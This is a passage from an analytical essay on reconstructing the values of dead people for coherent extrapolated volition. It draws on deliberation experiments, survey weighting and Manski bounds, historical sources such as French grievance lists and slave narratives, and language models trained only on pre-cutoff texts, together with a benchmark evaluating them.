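Correctly predicting how someone would change with age is different from predicting their idealised preferences. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports research in which people's values shifted predictably over their lives. An investigator who knew these patterns might predict the values of a ninety-year-old Menocchio quite well, but the prediction would mostly capture the effects of old age. As Arbital points out, not every change is an improvement, so CEV should ignore changes that do not come from learning or reflection.

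That is also why stability in ordinary life is limited evidence about F. Most people in these surveys learned little relevant to the questions during those years. But on gay rights, where leading politicians were changing their positions and news coverage was constant, answers to all six questions showed lasting change.

### What happens when people deliberate

Deliberation experiments come closer to idealisation because they are designed to give participants information and arguments. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which 523 registered American voters completed a long weekend of discussion at a Dallas hotel in September 2019. The voters received balanced briefing papers, discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. A control group of 844 answered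 the same survey questions without taking part.

Republicans and Democrats were sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals, and after the weekend their average positions were significantly closer on 20 of these. Some shifts reached 40 percentage points, while the control group's views hardly changed. Four days can evidently be enough to change attitudes a lot, even when they barely change over four years of ordinary life.

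The changes mostly did not last. When Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again ten months later for *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, the participants had moved much of the way back to their original views on policy, and the remaining effect seemed to disappear when they were compared with the control group. But some effect did last. A year after the weekend, the participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group.

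Fishkin and colleagues treat the answers people gave at the end of the weekend, when the arguments were fresh in their minds, as the considered ones. They explain later returns to earlier views by saying that memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news. An idealised person would not forget, so this seems right as far as forgetting goes. But some participants may have returned to their earlier views because they thought of a good objection at home, or because agreeing had been easier among friendly strangers. In those cases the later answer is the better one to use.

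The weekend also suggests that knowledge and discussion are hard to separate. In similar earlier experiments, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Yudkowsky, too, wants CEV to model people growing up together rather than alone. So an investigator has to choose whom Menocchio would talk to. He might reach different views with twelve other millers from Friuli than with twelve present-day Italians.

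Recent evidence suggests that how people's views change depends partly on who they deliberate with. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two online deliberations, with 6,342 people in the first and 1,529 in the second, and compared participants with randomly chosen controls. It ranked people from most opposed to most in favour on each question, before and after. The ranking changed more among participants than among controls, who only answered the survey twice, on 97% of questions in the first event and 93% in the second. Many individuals can therefore change places even when the average stays the same. In a third event with transcripts, groups tended to move towards the views their members had voiced, particularly when the speakers gave good reasons. The arguments were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain part of this.

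The most direct test of predicting from records how people's views change with reflection is based on a 2017 panel of South Koreans, who deliberated on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave language models the initial survey records of 498 respondents and had the models play those people in a simulated discussion. The simulated panel's opinions did not match the real panel's at the start, and they changed differently.

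Other experiments in the same paper, with invented Korean citizens, help explain why. Between 35% and 50% of the simulated citizens changed sides over three rounds of debate. But for five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same views when each citizen could see only its own earlier statements as they did with debate. With the main model, the group's starting views (all in favour, all against or evenly split) also made little difference on six of seven questions. This is worrying for anyone reconstructing the dead. If many simulated versions of Menocchio agreed in the end, whatever order they learned things in, that would look like evidence of a stable volition, but they might all have drifted towards the model's own leaning. Jang and colleagues gave the models short survey records and switched off their extended reasoning, so a more capable system with a full archive might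 do better.

Neither the surveys nor the deliberations come close to the conditions that idealisation assumes. The surveys follow people for years without teaching them anything in particular, while the deliberations teach people about a few policies over a few days, and they later forget what they learned. Under CEV, people would know everything the AI knows, have decades to think, and remember what they learned. No experiment has created those conditions. Menocchio would start even further from them, because he would first need the present-day education that the participants in these studies already had.

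### Horror at first sight

Yudkowsky asks how Americans of 1800 would react to the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that. He raises this because the builders of a CEV machine may want to look at the outcome before letting it run. He expects that something in any good future would horrify people today, and he doubts that people of the past should have a veto.

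Horror of this kind is evidence of a person's starting values, but it is much weaker evidence of their considered view, because people often come to accept things that once horrified them. Suppose an abolitionist is equally likely to accept or reject interracial marriage after long reflection. Suppose 95% of those who would finally reject it are horrified at first, as are 80% of those who would finally accept it. Horror then raises the probability of final rejection only from 50% to 95 / (95 + 80), or about 54%. A calm reaction would be more informative, lowering that probability to 5 / (5 + 20), or 20%.

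What a person says about his horror is more helpful for predicting whether it would survive knowledge and reflection. If an abolitionist objects to interracial couples because he believes their children are sickly, correcting that belief could change his mind. But if he would still object after learning every relevant fact and meeting such families, his objection is probably part of his considered view.

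An investigator should allow that some of a dead person's horror at the modern world might survive knowledge and reflection. A visitor from 1800 would presumably be appalled that the United States in 2000 kept thousands of nuclear weapons, many of them ready to launch. Szilard understood nuclear weapons as well as anyone, and he was appalled by them.

### Two orders of learning

The abolitionist who doubts abolition after seeing interracial marriage has learned things in an unfortunate order. An invented example shows how order matters. A woman in Pennsylvania in 1800 dislikes slavery but has thought little about equality. Her support for treating Black and white people alike is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and she will have two lessons.

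- **Testimony**, the memoirs of people who escaped slavery. If her support is at least 3, reading them raises it by 3. Below that she distrusts the writers, and it rises by only 1.
- **The future**, a view of ordinary American life in 2000, including interracial families. If her support is at least 6, this raises it by 1, because she sees families much like her own. Below that she takes it as a warning, and her support falls by 3, though never below 0.

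| Order | Start | After the first lesson | After the second lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony, then the future | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| The future, then testimony | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The same woman, given the same lessons in a different order, ends up a firm supporter of equality in one case and an opponent in the other. The order matters because the effect of each lesson depends on what she already values when she learns it. If each lesson always moved her by a fixed amount, the order would make no difference.

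Repeating both lessons in the same order does not make the two versions agree. The first rises to 10 and stays there, while the second drops to 1 and returns to 1 after each repetition. Three more readings of the testimony alone would take the second version from 2 to 9, but a designer who keeps teaching her until she reaches the higher number has chosen the answer for her. To predict how a real person would change, an investigator would need to know that person's thresholds, and few people left records of enough changes of mind to estimate even one threshold.

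Yudkowsky accepts that tiny causes, such as a bird chirping outside the programmers' window, could change where humanity ends up, and he does not much mind if there are several good endpoints. That may be reasonable for a civilisation choosing among good futures, but it is less reassuring when the aim is to represent one dead woman, because her view would count for opposite sides depending on which of her two endpoints she reached.

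Arbital discusses a living person whose wishes about pizza vary widely depending on how someone explains a problem to them. It suggests falling back on something simpler, such as giving them what they would pick without the explanation or what they would most enjoy, or letting them choose. The woman in Pennsylvania can no longer enjoy or choose anything, which leaves only what she would have picked without the explanation. That means keeping her starting value of 4 unless every reasonable order of learning would move it in the same direction.

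## Estimating the values of people who left no record

A farmer who lived in 3000 BCE left nothing that shows his values, let alone how they would change. An investigator who wants to include him has to infer his values from those of other people, such as the few of his time who left traces, later villagers whose views somebody wrote down, or people in general. Survey statisticians face a milder version of this problem when some groups respond less often than others.

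### Reweighting the people on record

The usual remedy gives extra weight to people from groups that rarely get into the record. Someone who had one chance in five of being there counts as five people, and someone who had one chance in 450 counts as 450. As a formula, known as inverse probability weighting, this is

estimated share = Σ(yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ(1 / πᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if recorded person i held the view and 0 if not, πᵢ is the chance that such a person would end up on record, and the sums run over everyone who did.

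Suppose we want to know whether the 10,000 adults in a district wanted the local lord to keep his court. Of these adults, 1,000 could write. Statements survive from 200 of the writers and from 20 peasants whose words a clerk took down.

| Group | Adults | On record | In favour | Chance of being on record | Weight of each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 1 in 5 | 5 |
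| Peasants | 9,000 | 20 | 4 | 1 in 450 | 450 |

A simple count finds 124 of 220 people in favour, or 56%. The weighted estimate is

(120 × 5 + 4 × 450) / 10,000 = 24%

so a small majority becomes a clear minority. The new figure depends almost entirely on twenty peasants. If one more of them had favoured the court, it would have been 28.5%, and the margin of error is about 16 points either way.

The method also assumes that, within each group, people's views did not affect their chances of being recorded. If peasants mostly met the clerk because they had quarrelled with the court, its opponents might have been twice as likely as its supporters to be recorded. In that case, a third of the peasants supported the court, rather than a fifth, and the figure for the district is 36%. The investigator also needs to know each group's chance of being recorded, which usually requires a separate count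 of the population, such as a tax list.

Suppose that 3,000 of the peasants were herders in the hills, where no clerk ever went. The formula cannot divide by their chance of being on record, which is zero, so in practice they add nothing to either sum. The formula then gives an estimate for only the other 7,000 adults, and the investigator could not detect the gap from the 220 statements. Treating the herders like the other peasants would fill the gap, but only by assuming that the two groups thought alike. The farmer of 3000 BCE and nearly everyone else of his generation also had no chance of being on record.

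### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to work out what incomplete data establish without any assumption about the people who are missing. Let q be the share of the population on record and m the share of those people who held the view. The lowest possible figure for the whole population comes from supposing that nobody else held it, and the highest from supposing that everybody else did:

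qm ≤ true share ≤ qm + (1 − q)

If 2% of people are on record and 70% of them held a view, the share of the whole population that held it is at least 1.4% (0.02 × 0.7), which assumes that nobody in the unrecorded 98% held it. The upper bound is 99.4%, which assumes that all of them did.

The upper and lower bounds on the share of the dead who held a view always differ by 1 − q, where q is the share whose view is recorded, so finding more letters by the same people does not narrow the gap. At most about 9% of the dead could have written anything. Even if all of them had stated a view and every statement had survived, the bounds would still be about 91 percentage points apart.

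Narrowing them further requires an assumption about the people who are missing.

| Assumption about the unrecorded 98% | Possible share of the whole population |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% to 99.4% |
| They held the view no more often than people on record | 1.4% to 70% |
| Their share was within 20 points of the recorded share | 50.4% to 89.6% |
| They held it exactly as often | 70% |

Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe them. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility. The third row's conclusion that a majority held the view depends on the choice of 20 points. With 25 points, the lower bound would be below half. Choosing a defensible number requires evidence of how far unrecorded people have differed from recorded ones, and a few unusual sources provide some.

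### Sources that reach further down

In January 1789 the French king ordered communities across the country to send delegates to a national assembly, the Estates General, with written lists of their grievances. Some 40,000 rural communities drew one up, nearly all of them that spring. In *Officially Solicited Petitions*, the sociologists Shapiro and Markoff say the great advantage of these lists is that nobles, clergy, townspeople and villagers wrote theirs within a few weeks of each other and in much the same format. They sampled 748 rural parishes, added 166 lists from nobles and 198 from the Third Estate (the commoners' higher assemblies, which townspeople dominated), and recorded the subject of each grievance, about 100,000 in all, and the action it demanded.

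The comparison offers a rare chance to see how wrong an investigator would be with only the educated people's documents. *Peasants Protest* (Markoff, 1990) reports that censorship was among the ten most common topics for both the nobles and the Third Estate, but ranked 233rd for the parishes. Lost documents explain little of this difference. Lists from districts with larger towns survived somewhat more often, but Markoff judges the survival biases to be few and small.

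The rules also kept most women out of the assemblies and gave Protestants none of their own. A list records what a meeting agreed to tell the king, rather than what each villager wanted. Fewer than 1% of the parish lists complained about food, even though prices were soaring that spring and people in many places were rioting over them, so silence in the lists is not good evidence of indifference. Shapiro and Markoff suspect that villagers avoided the subject because it divided families with grain to sell from families who had to buy it.

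Fear of the lord seems to have muted complaints less than one might expect. In many villages the lord's own judge chaired the meeting, but complaints about the lord's rights were as numerous and as strong there as elsewhere. Nobles may have been more cautious than villagers. The more the Third Estate's lists discussed a right of lordship, the less often nobles asked to keep it, with a correlation of −0.69 across the dozen rights nobles discussed most.

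Interviews can reach individuals whom a village list would hide. Between 1936 and 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, an American government program for unemployed writers, collected accounts from people who had been enslaved before 1865. Norman Yetman, a historian of the collection, says it contains more than 2,300 first-person accounts.

The main filter here was the interviewers, most of whom were white, in a region where a Black person could be in danger for criticising white people. Slate's *Is the Greatest Collection of Slave Narratives Tainted by Racism?* (2016) describes how Josephine Anderson of Florida told a white interviewer a ghost story about a white man who walked beside her along the railway, slowing when she slowed and stopping when she stopped. It may have been just a ghost story, or a safe way to describe being watched.

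Two interviews from Charleston, filed under Susan Hamlin and Susan Hamilton, appear to come from the same woman. She told a white interviewer that her owner had been a good man, but told a Black interviewer about whippings and the sale of family members. Others probably adjusted their answers too. According to McMaster University's *Limitations and Value of the Collection*, Yetman found that significantly more people spoke of violence and mistreatment to Black interviewers than to white ones. The difference gives a rough idea of how much the interviewer's race affected the answers, although nobody assigned interviewers at random.

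Editing made the interviewers' influence harder to see. *The Activist History Review* (2020) explains that project editors often cut the interviewers' remarks so that a conversation would read as direct testimony. According to *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection*, an essay published with the interviews, some staff also rewrote or censored accounts. The essay adds that many interviewers ignored the standard questionnaire, while others followed it so closely that they got stilted answers.

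Someone who was twenty when slavery ended would have been over ninety by 1937, so most of those interviewed had known slavery only as children or teenagers. People who died enslaved had no chance of being interviewed. Giving more weight to the oldest speakers would not represent them, for the same reason that no weighting could represent the herders.

Folklore comes from people who could not write, and it can be much older than the person who told it. In *Folklore*, the economists Michalopoulos and Xue (2021) used a catalogue of motifs from the oral traditions of about 1,000 societies. They first checked that the motifs matched known facts about where and how each group lived, then used them to fill gaps in what anthropologists had recorded about political organisation, gods and trade. They also found that communities in whose tales tricksters are more often punished are more trusting today.

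A tale about a punished cheat could circulate either where people despise cheating or where they see a lot of it. The correlation with trust is encouraging because it favours the first explanation. But a motif is recorded for a whole society, including members who found the story tedious or sided with the trickster. Collectors also wrote down most of these tales from living tellers in the last two centuries. Even if some plots are thousands of years old, nobody can show that the farmer's village told them, or that its people drew the same moral.

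### Scoring old texts for psychological traits

Historical psychology tries to measure the attitudes of past people with the tools psychologists use on the living. One approach compares old texts with the items on a modern questionnaire, as if the writer had filled it in. *Surveying the Dead Minds* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to classical Chinese, the written language of educated people in China for some two thousand years.

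They began with English questionnaires on traits such as traditionalism. Instead of translating each item, they searched for a quotation from a real classical text that meant roughly the same thing, and removed poor matches by hand. A language model then turned every quotation, and every passage to be scored, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The model gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. If a is the list for a questionnaire item and b the list for a passage, their similarity is

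cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. A passage's score for a trait is its average similarity to all the items, and a writer's score is the average over everything that writer left.

Chen and colleagues checked their estimates against a rare source of ground truth for people who died nine centuries ago, a political scientist's classification of how 137 major Chinese officials viewed the reforms of the statesman Wang Anshi. Wang pushed through these large economic and administrative reforms in the eleventh century, and they divided the government. Officials whose writings scored higher on traditionalism and respect for authority tended to oppose the reforms, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.47.

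These correlations are useful for describing a group but are weak evidence about any one person. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, an investigator who guessed that the higher-scoring of two officials was less friendly to reform would be right about 59% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores also may not measure a trait. Opponents of a reform have reason to write about the wisdom of the old ways whatever their temperament, and some of the scored writings may have been contributions to the dispute. Reformers could use the same language, as Wang did when he defended his programme by appealing to the *Rites of Zhou*, an ancient classic.

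All these officials also belonged to a small, highly educated elite. *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers* (Mutaf, Ylandilolu and Atari, 2026) applied the method to records that include many more kinds of people. It used 54,670 entries from 21 courts in Istanbul, dated between 1513 and 1911. The entries cover marriages, debts, killings, inheritances and the freeing of slaves.

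To measure individualism, collectivism and honour, the researchers translated questionnaire items into Ottoman Turkish and wrote five sentences that agreed with each item and five that opposed it. They scored each record by how much closer it was to the agreeing sentences than to the opposing ones. As a check, three annotators trained in Ottoman history or Turkish philology labelled 440 records by hand. They often disagreed about collectivism, which one annotator found in 205 records and another in 29.

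Mutaf and colleagues compared the scores with the labels by measuring how often a record with the trait outscored one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their three specially trained models got 0.42 to 0.56 for individualism, 0.53 to 0.73 for collectivism, and 0.65 to 0.70 for honour. One general-purpose model reached 0.80 for honour, but that figure is uncertain because only 31 of the labelled records contained honour. A language model that read each record after seeing a few examples did far better on individualism than the similarity scores did.

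The records with the highest scores help explain these results. All of the top ten for individualism concerned the freeing of slaves, and such deeds also dominated the top ten for honour. Religious endowments dominated the top ten for collectivism. Mutaf and colleagues see a meaningful link between freeing slaves and individualism, because a deed of freedom turns someone from property into a legal person, but they warn that the honour scores may reflect stock legal phrases. They conclude that the scores describe the language of the courts and do not estimate the psychology of the population.

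In one record, Mehmed Çelebi declares that he has freed an enslaved Russian woman named Ruhsâni for the sake of God. Most archives leave out people like her. This entry preserves her name, origin and new legal status, but the declaration is her former owner's, so a high score for individualism is not evidence of what she wanted.

In one record, a man named Musa Efendi endows a house for a religious teacher, his own descendants and eventually the poor. He then tries to take the gift back, and the court refuses. The lawsuit was probably a formality rather than a sign of regret, since founders of Ottoman endowments commonly brought one so that a judge could declare the gift irrevocable. The gift may have been generous, but endowing property was also a common way to keep it in the family.

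### Whether predicting a population is enough

Perhaps this detail doesn't matter, because an AI that acts on agreement needs to know only what people wanted on the whole. Yudkowsky makes this argument about living people, writing that very crude models of modern people, built from very little information, might be enough to predict some aspects of humanity's volition. If the AI gave humanity only what he calls emergency first aid, it would need to know only the measures on which most people's possible volitions agreed.

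Populations are easier to predict than individuals because mistakes about different people partly cancel out. If an investigator overestimates one man's piety and underestimates his neighbour's, the average for the two may be about right. The cancelling works only on mistakes that are independent of each other. Suppose that estimates of individuals are typically off by σ for reasons peculiar to each person, and that all of them are also off by the same amount s. For n people, the typical error in the average is then

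√(s² + σ²/n)

With an individual error (σ) of 40 points and a shared error (s) of 15, the total error is about 15.5 points for a hundred people and 15.0 for a million, because adding people averages out their individual errors but does not reduce the error they share.

A pollster can make s small for a living population by choosing people at random and asking them, but nobody can do that with the dead. Mistakes about unrecorded people are likely to be shared, because an investigator would base all the estimates on the same few texts, the same later villages or the same theory of human nature. If the investigator thinks early farmers were more peaceful than they were, the estimates for all of them will be wrong in the same direction.

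Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs a representative sample, or at least a reliable way to correct an unrepresentative one. A population's values are usually easier to estimate than an individual's, but without such a sample or correction, that advantage can disappear. An investigator can say more about what Szilard wanted than about what the people of the Nile valley wanted in 3000 BCE, even though Szilard was one rather eccentric man.

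Even if the AI could predict what a population wanted, it would need to know how strongly people felt to work out what they would contribute to CEV, which weighs the strength of wishes as well as their number. The French lists show that written demands could almost entirely omit a subject people felt strongly enough about to riot over.

### Whether idealised values would converge anyway

Starting values would matter less if people's values grew more alike as they learned and reflected. If a hunter, a bishop and a physicist would all end up with similar values, the AI could work out the farmer's volition by starting from almost anyone. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect some convergence. Some disagreements come from different guesses about facts, which knowledge would correct. Others come from poor solutions to problems, which more thought would improve, or from impulses that would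 matter less in the people we wish we were.

He also suggests that goodwill adds up in a way that hatred does not. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, so their wishes cancel. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, and their wishes reinforce each other.

Hatreds between groups cancel out only if they are evenly matched. If nine groups despise a tenth and the tenth wants to be left alone, the hostility adds up instead. Including the dead would add many such cases, because many past societies agreed that women should obey men or that captives could be enslaved. Reflection might remove these views where cancelling would not, but it would have to change the minds of people who benefited from these arrangements as well as those who suffered under them.

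People like Gandhi and King are also overrepresented in historical records. Yudkowsky raises this worry himself, noting that history books seldom include interviews with ordinary people. He considers the possibility that only 20% of people are nice, or care about being nice, and that this minority accounts for all the famous examples of kindness that people like to retell. He thinks it more likely that most people want to be better than they are, but admits that this is an intuition and could be wrong.

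Convergence would make records unnecessary only if three conditions held. People's disagreements would have to come mostly from ignorance and poor reasoning, rather than from basic differences in what they want. The order in which they learned things would have to make little difference in the end, unlike in the case of the woman in Pennsylvania. And reflection would have to lead people of 3000 BCE to the same values as people today, which nobody can test.

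Yudkowsky accepts that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent, and says the AI must not force an agreement that does not exist. He guesses, more cautiously, that volitions are more likely to converge where the need is more obvious. That is plausible for the farmer too. He would very probably have wanted fewer children to die, and he would still want that after learning what causes disease.

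If the convergence argument succeeds completely, it removes the reason for counting a dead person who left no record, because the AI could extrapolate the values of the living, whom it can examine, and get the same answer. If convergence is only partial, the AI cannot use the argument to learn how the dead differed from the living on the remaining questions, because the argument sets such differences aside.

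### A prior about the farmer

An investigator who knew only about human nature in general could still say with some confidence that a farmer who left no record loved his children, disliked pain, cared what his neighbours thought of him and resented being cheated. These assumptions are part of a prior, which is what someone assumes about a person before examining any trace of that person. Evidence from the farmer's region could refine it. If archaeologists found that every house in his village was about the same size and that the village had one large grain store, they might reasonably think it more likely that people there favoured sharing.

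A prior about someone's values becomes a reconstruction of that person only when evidence about them changes it. For example, one woman's unusually large gift to the poor changed the estimate of her motives. The farmer left no such evidence, so the estimate of his values is still the prior.

The farmer might have had a neighbour of the same age with the same amount of land. One of them might have been generous and hated the priests, while the other was violent and devout. An investigator with no record of either man must assign them identical values, and would assign the same ones if their characters were swapped. The estimate might be quite accurate about farmers in that valley, but nothing in it would be true of one man and false of the other.

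The difference affects the total when an AI adds up many people's views. Suppose the prior is that 80% of a thousand such farmers would support some proposal. An AI that counts every farmer as a supporter overcounts support by two hundred. If it instead gives each farmer 0.8 of a vote in favour and 0.2 against, the total is right, provided the 80% is right. But the farmers' votes are then all identical, and together they contain no more information than the 80% figure.

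The level of support an investigator assumes among people who left no record could decide whether a proposal has a majority. Based on the Population Reference Bureau's numbers, about 9.6 billion people born before 3000 BCE survived childhood, and they left no writing. If 60% of the 8 billion people now alive would favour a proposal on reflection, and everyone counts equally, then assuming 50% support among the 9.6 billion gives total support of 54.5%. Assuming 40% gives 49%. Without any assumption about them, total support could be anywhere from 27% to 82%.

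Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would do more than count votes, and its safeguard for uncertain volitions should keep guesses about the values of people who left no record from deciding anything. A farmer whose values could be estimated only from a prior would add almost nothing to either side of a question.

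## What language models trained on old texts can show

An investigator with no trace of a particular farmer or miller needs a prior, and general knowledge of human nature provides only a crude one. A historical language model might provide a better one. Developers train it only, or almost only, on texts written before a chosen date, so its answers depend more on what people of the period wrote and less on what someone today supposes about them.

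Much of the interest in these models goes back to a short opinion article by four behavioural scientists, *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024). The scientists hoped that such a model could reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people whose writings it was trained on. Psychologists could then run surveys and experiments on simulated members of societies that no longer exist. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the article's name for these simulated people, "faux individuals", and its claim that in principle their responses can reflect the psychology of past societies. If that is right, an AI could survey a simulated population of 1850 and learn much of what it needs to know about that population's starting values.

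### Building a historical model

Asking a modern model to answer as a Victorian would be cheaper than training a model only on old texts, but the answers can be anachronistic. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make its own prose fit the period. Further training on old texts produced imitations that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from real period prose. A modern model's training text also includes accounts of later events. If the model plays someone from 1913 and predicts a long war, nobody can tell from its answer whether the war was foreseeable at the time.

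Developers of historical models therefore train them from scratch. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its developers collected 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States.

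Software must first turn the printed pages into text, and conventional programs make many mistakes. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models learned only about 30% as efficiently from the text these programs produced as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer AI programs read old pages more accurately, but they tend to insert modern facts.

The developers then have to remove anything written after the cutoff, such as a modern editor's introduction to an old book. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing phrases that revealed a later date, but Talkie still has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after 1945. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, had the same problem with their model, TypewriterLM, which drew on the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 in one answer.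 They traced the information to a publication that had been included by mistake because it was catalogued under the year its series began.

Classical Chinese texts are harder to date because the open collections give no publication dates and the written language changed slowly. For the model in *Lüshi-1840* (2026), Alex Liu first dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. That rule assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting collection effectively ended in 1644 but contained twentieth-century material. Liu then had a modern language model classify most of the books from their titles, categories and opening lines, and deleted paragraphs that contained obviously later names. A search for other signs of late writing still found at least four whole books from after 1840 and a medical classic with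 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor.

Training on old text alone produces a model that continues a passage but does not hold a conversation. To make Talkie conversational, Levine and colleagues turned old etiquette books, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias into questions and answers. They then used Claude, a modern model made by Anthropic, to judge Talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. They admit that this shapes Talkie's behaviour anachronistically. After this process, an earlier, smaller version answered in the style of a web article made of lists.

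Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word in a sample answer to appear in the old passage it was based on, apart from a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". This kept out modern vocabulary. But modern models still ranked and filtered the samples, so present-day ideas of a good answer may have affected which old sentences TypewriterLM learned to imitate.

| | Talkie-1930 | TypewriterLM | Lüshi-1840 |
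|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English | English | Classical Chinese |
| Intended cutoff | End of 1930 | 1913 | 1840 |
| Parameters | 13 billion | 7.24 billion | 983 million |
| Training text | 260 billion tokens | 54 billion tokens | 1.28 billion characters |
| Main sources | Books, newspapers, journals, patents, court cases | Books, about 98% of the text from Harvard's library | Books from two open collections |
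| Conversational tuning | Old manuals, then judgements and practice conversations from Claude | Answers limited to words in old passages | None |
| Later material found | Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations | The founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, the Civil Rights Act | Whole books, prefaces and editors' notes |

### Whether the cutoff holds

One test measures surprisal, which is how improbable a text is according to a model. If the model gives a passage probability P, its surprisal is −log₂P bits, so a passage with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Surprisal per character should rise for passages about events after the model's training cutoff.

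Liu tested this on Chinese annals that later historians compiled year by year. Relative to a modern model, Lüshi-1840's surprisal was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. For modern models, the two periods were about equal. But the rise began well before 1840, because the court chronicles that dominate the later part of the training text end in 1820. None of Liu's tests on the model revealed the late books that the search had found.

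Luo and colleagues also questioned several models about 1,744 historical events. One version of TypewriterLM gave some correct information about 20% of the events before its cutoff and 0.6% of those after it. Talkie did so for 53% and 0.9%. The rates after the cutoff suggest little leakage, but TypewriterLM might contain later facts that the questions failed to bring out, since they drew correct information about only a fifth of the earlier events.

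Leaked values are a worse problem than leaked facts for reconstructing what people wanted. Luo and colleagues warn that their model may have absorbed social values from after 1913, which their tests would not detect. An answer that mentions the Civil Rights Act is obviously contaminated, but one slightly more favourable to votes for women than writers of 1913 were would look like a finding about 1913.

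Even a perfect cutoff would not place the model in a particular year, because it would exclude only later texts. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested Talkie before its release, asked 100 copies of it "what year is it?" In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, he reports that the median answer was around 1860. Asked who was president of the United States, one copy named Buchanan and predicted that Lincoln would follow him. Breen attributes some of Talkie's Victorian manner to its tuning on books such as an etiquette manual of 1859. Talkie's answer to a question about divorce might therefore depend partly on which manuals the developers chose. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) objects to the tagline "an LM from 1930" because it suggests that users are talking with someone from the past.

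### The Chronologic benchmark

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing between 1831 and 1930. Living people cannot supply the correct answers, so the researchers took nearly all of them from 187 texts of the period. They began with a random selection and rejected famous authors, whose words a modern model might have memorised. They then added authors whom such a selection tends to miss, including women, a formerly enslaved man who wrote about his life, and writers who published books in English in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo.

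The benchmark has 866 questions. In 359 of them, the model fills a gap in a text. In another 273, it writes a passage or a line of dialogue. The remaining 234 test knowledge, inference or the ability to decline a question that nobody could have answered at the time. Each question comes with a description of its context, which often includes the kind of person the answer should come from.

That description matters, for example, in a question about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. The description specifies a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician, nationalist and historian. Basu credited Indians, and noted that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay's famous memorandum on the subject. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report, according to which Macaulay had been the deciding influence.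 Both answers are authentic to the period, but only the correct one is close to Basu's.

Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. Likelihood scoring compares the probability a model gives the authentic answer with the probabilities it gives wrong or anachronistic ones. In free generation, the model writes its own answer and another model judges it.

For 520 of the simpler questions, the judge only had to decide whether the answer was at least as good as the authentic one. The other 346, including all the writing tasks, needed a graded scale. The judge compared each answer with several reference answers, some authentic and some not, and the researchers used the results to estimate a strength θ for each answer. In this approach, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that answer i beats answer j is

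P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

They then converted the difference between an answer's strength and the average strength of the authentic answers into a score. They chose 90 as the average score for an authentic answer held out of the comparison, and set the scale accordingly.

| Model | Scoring | Filling gaps | Writing | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before conversational tuning | Likelihood | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
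| Talkie's modern twin, trained on web text | Likelihood | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, a modern model | Likelihood | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Talkie, after conversational tuning | Free generation | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Free generation | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Free generation | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Free generation | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

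The likelihood figures are the percentages of questions on which the model gave the authentic answer the highest probability. Talkie led in every category, and its advantage over its modern twin, which has the same design, is good evidence that training on old text matters. But each question has three to seven wrong answers, so random guessing would be right about 12% to 25% of the time. Talkie's 25% on the writing questions is at best about twice the rate of guessing.

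In free generation, the large modern models scored highest by a wide margin. Six human readers helped check the scale, and the researchers estimate that every ten points between two models adds about five percentage points to the chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring one. By that estimate, readers would prefer GPT-5.6's writing to Talkie's about 69% of the time. The benchmark did not rank Anthropic's models, because Claude models were the judges.

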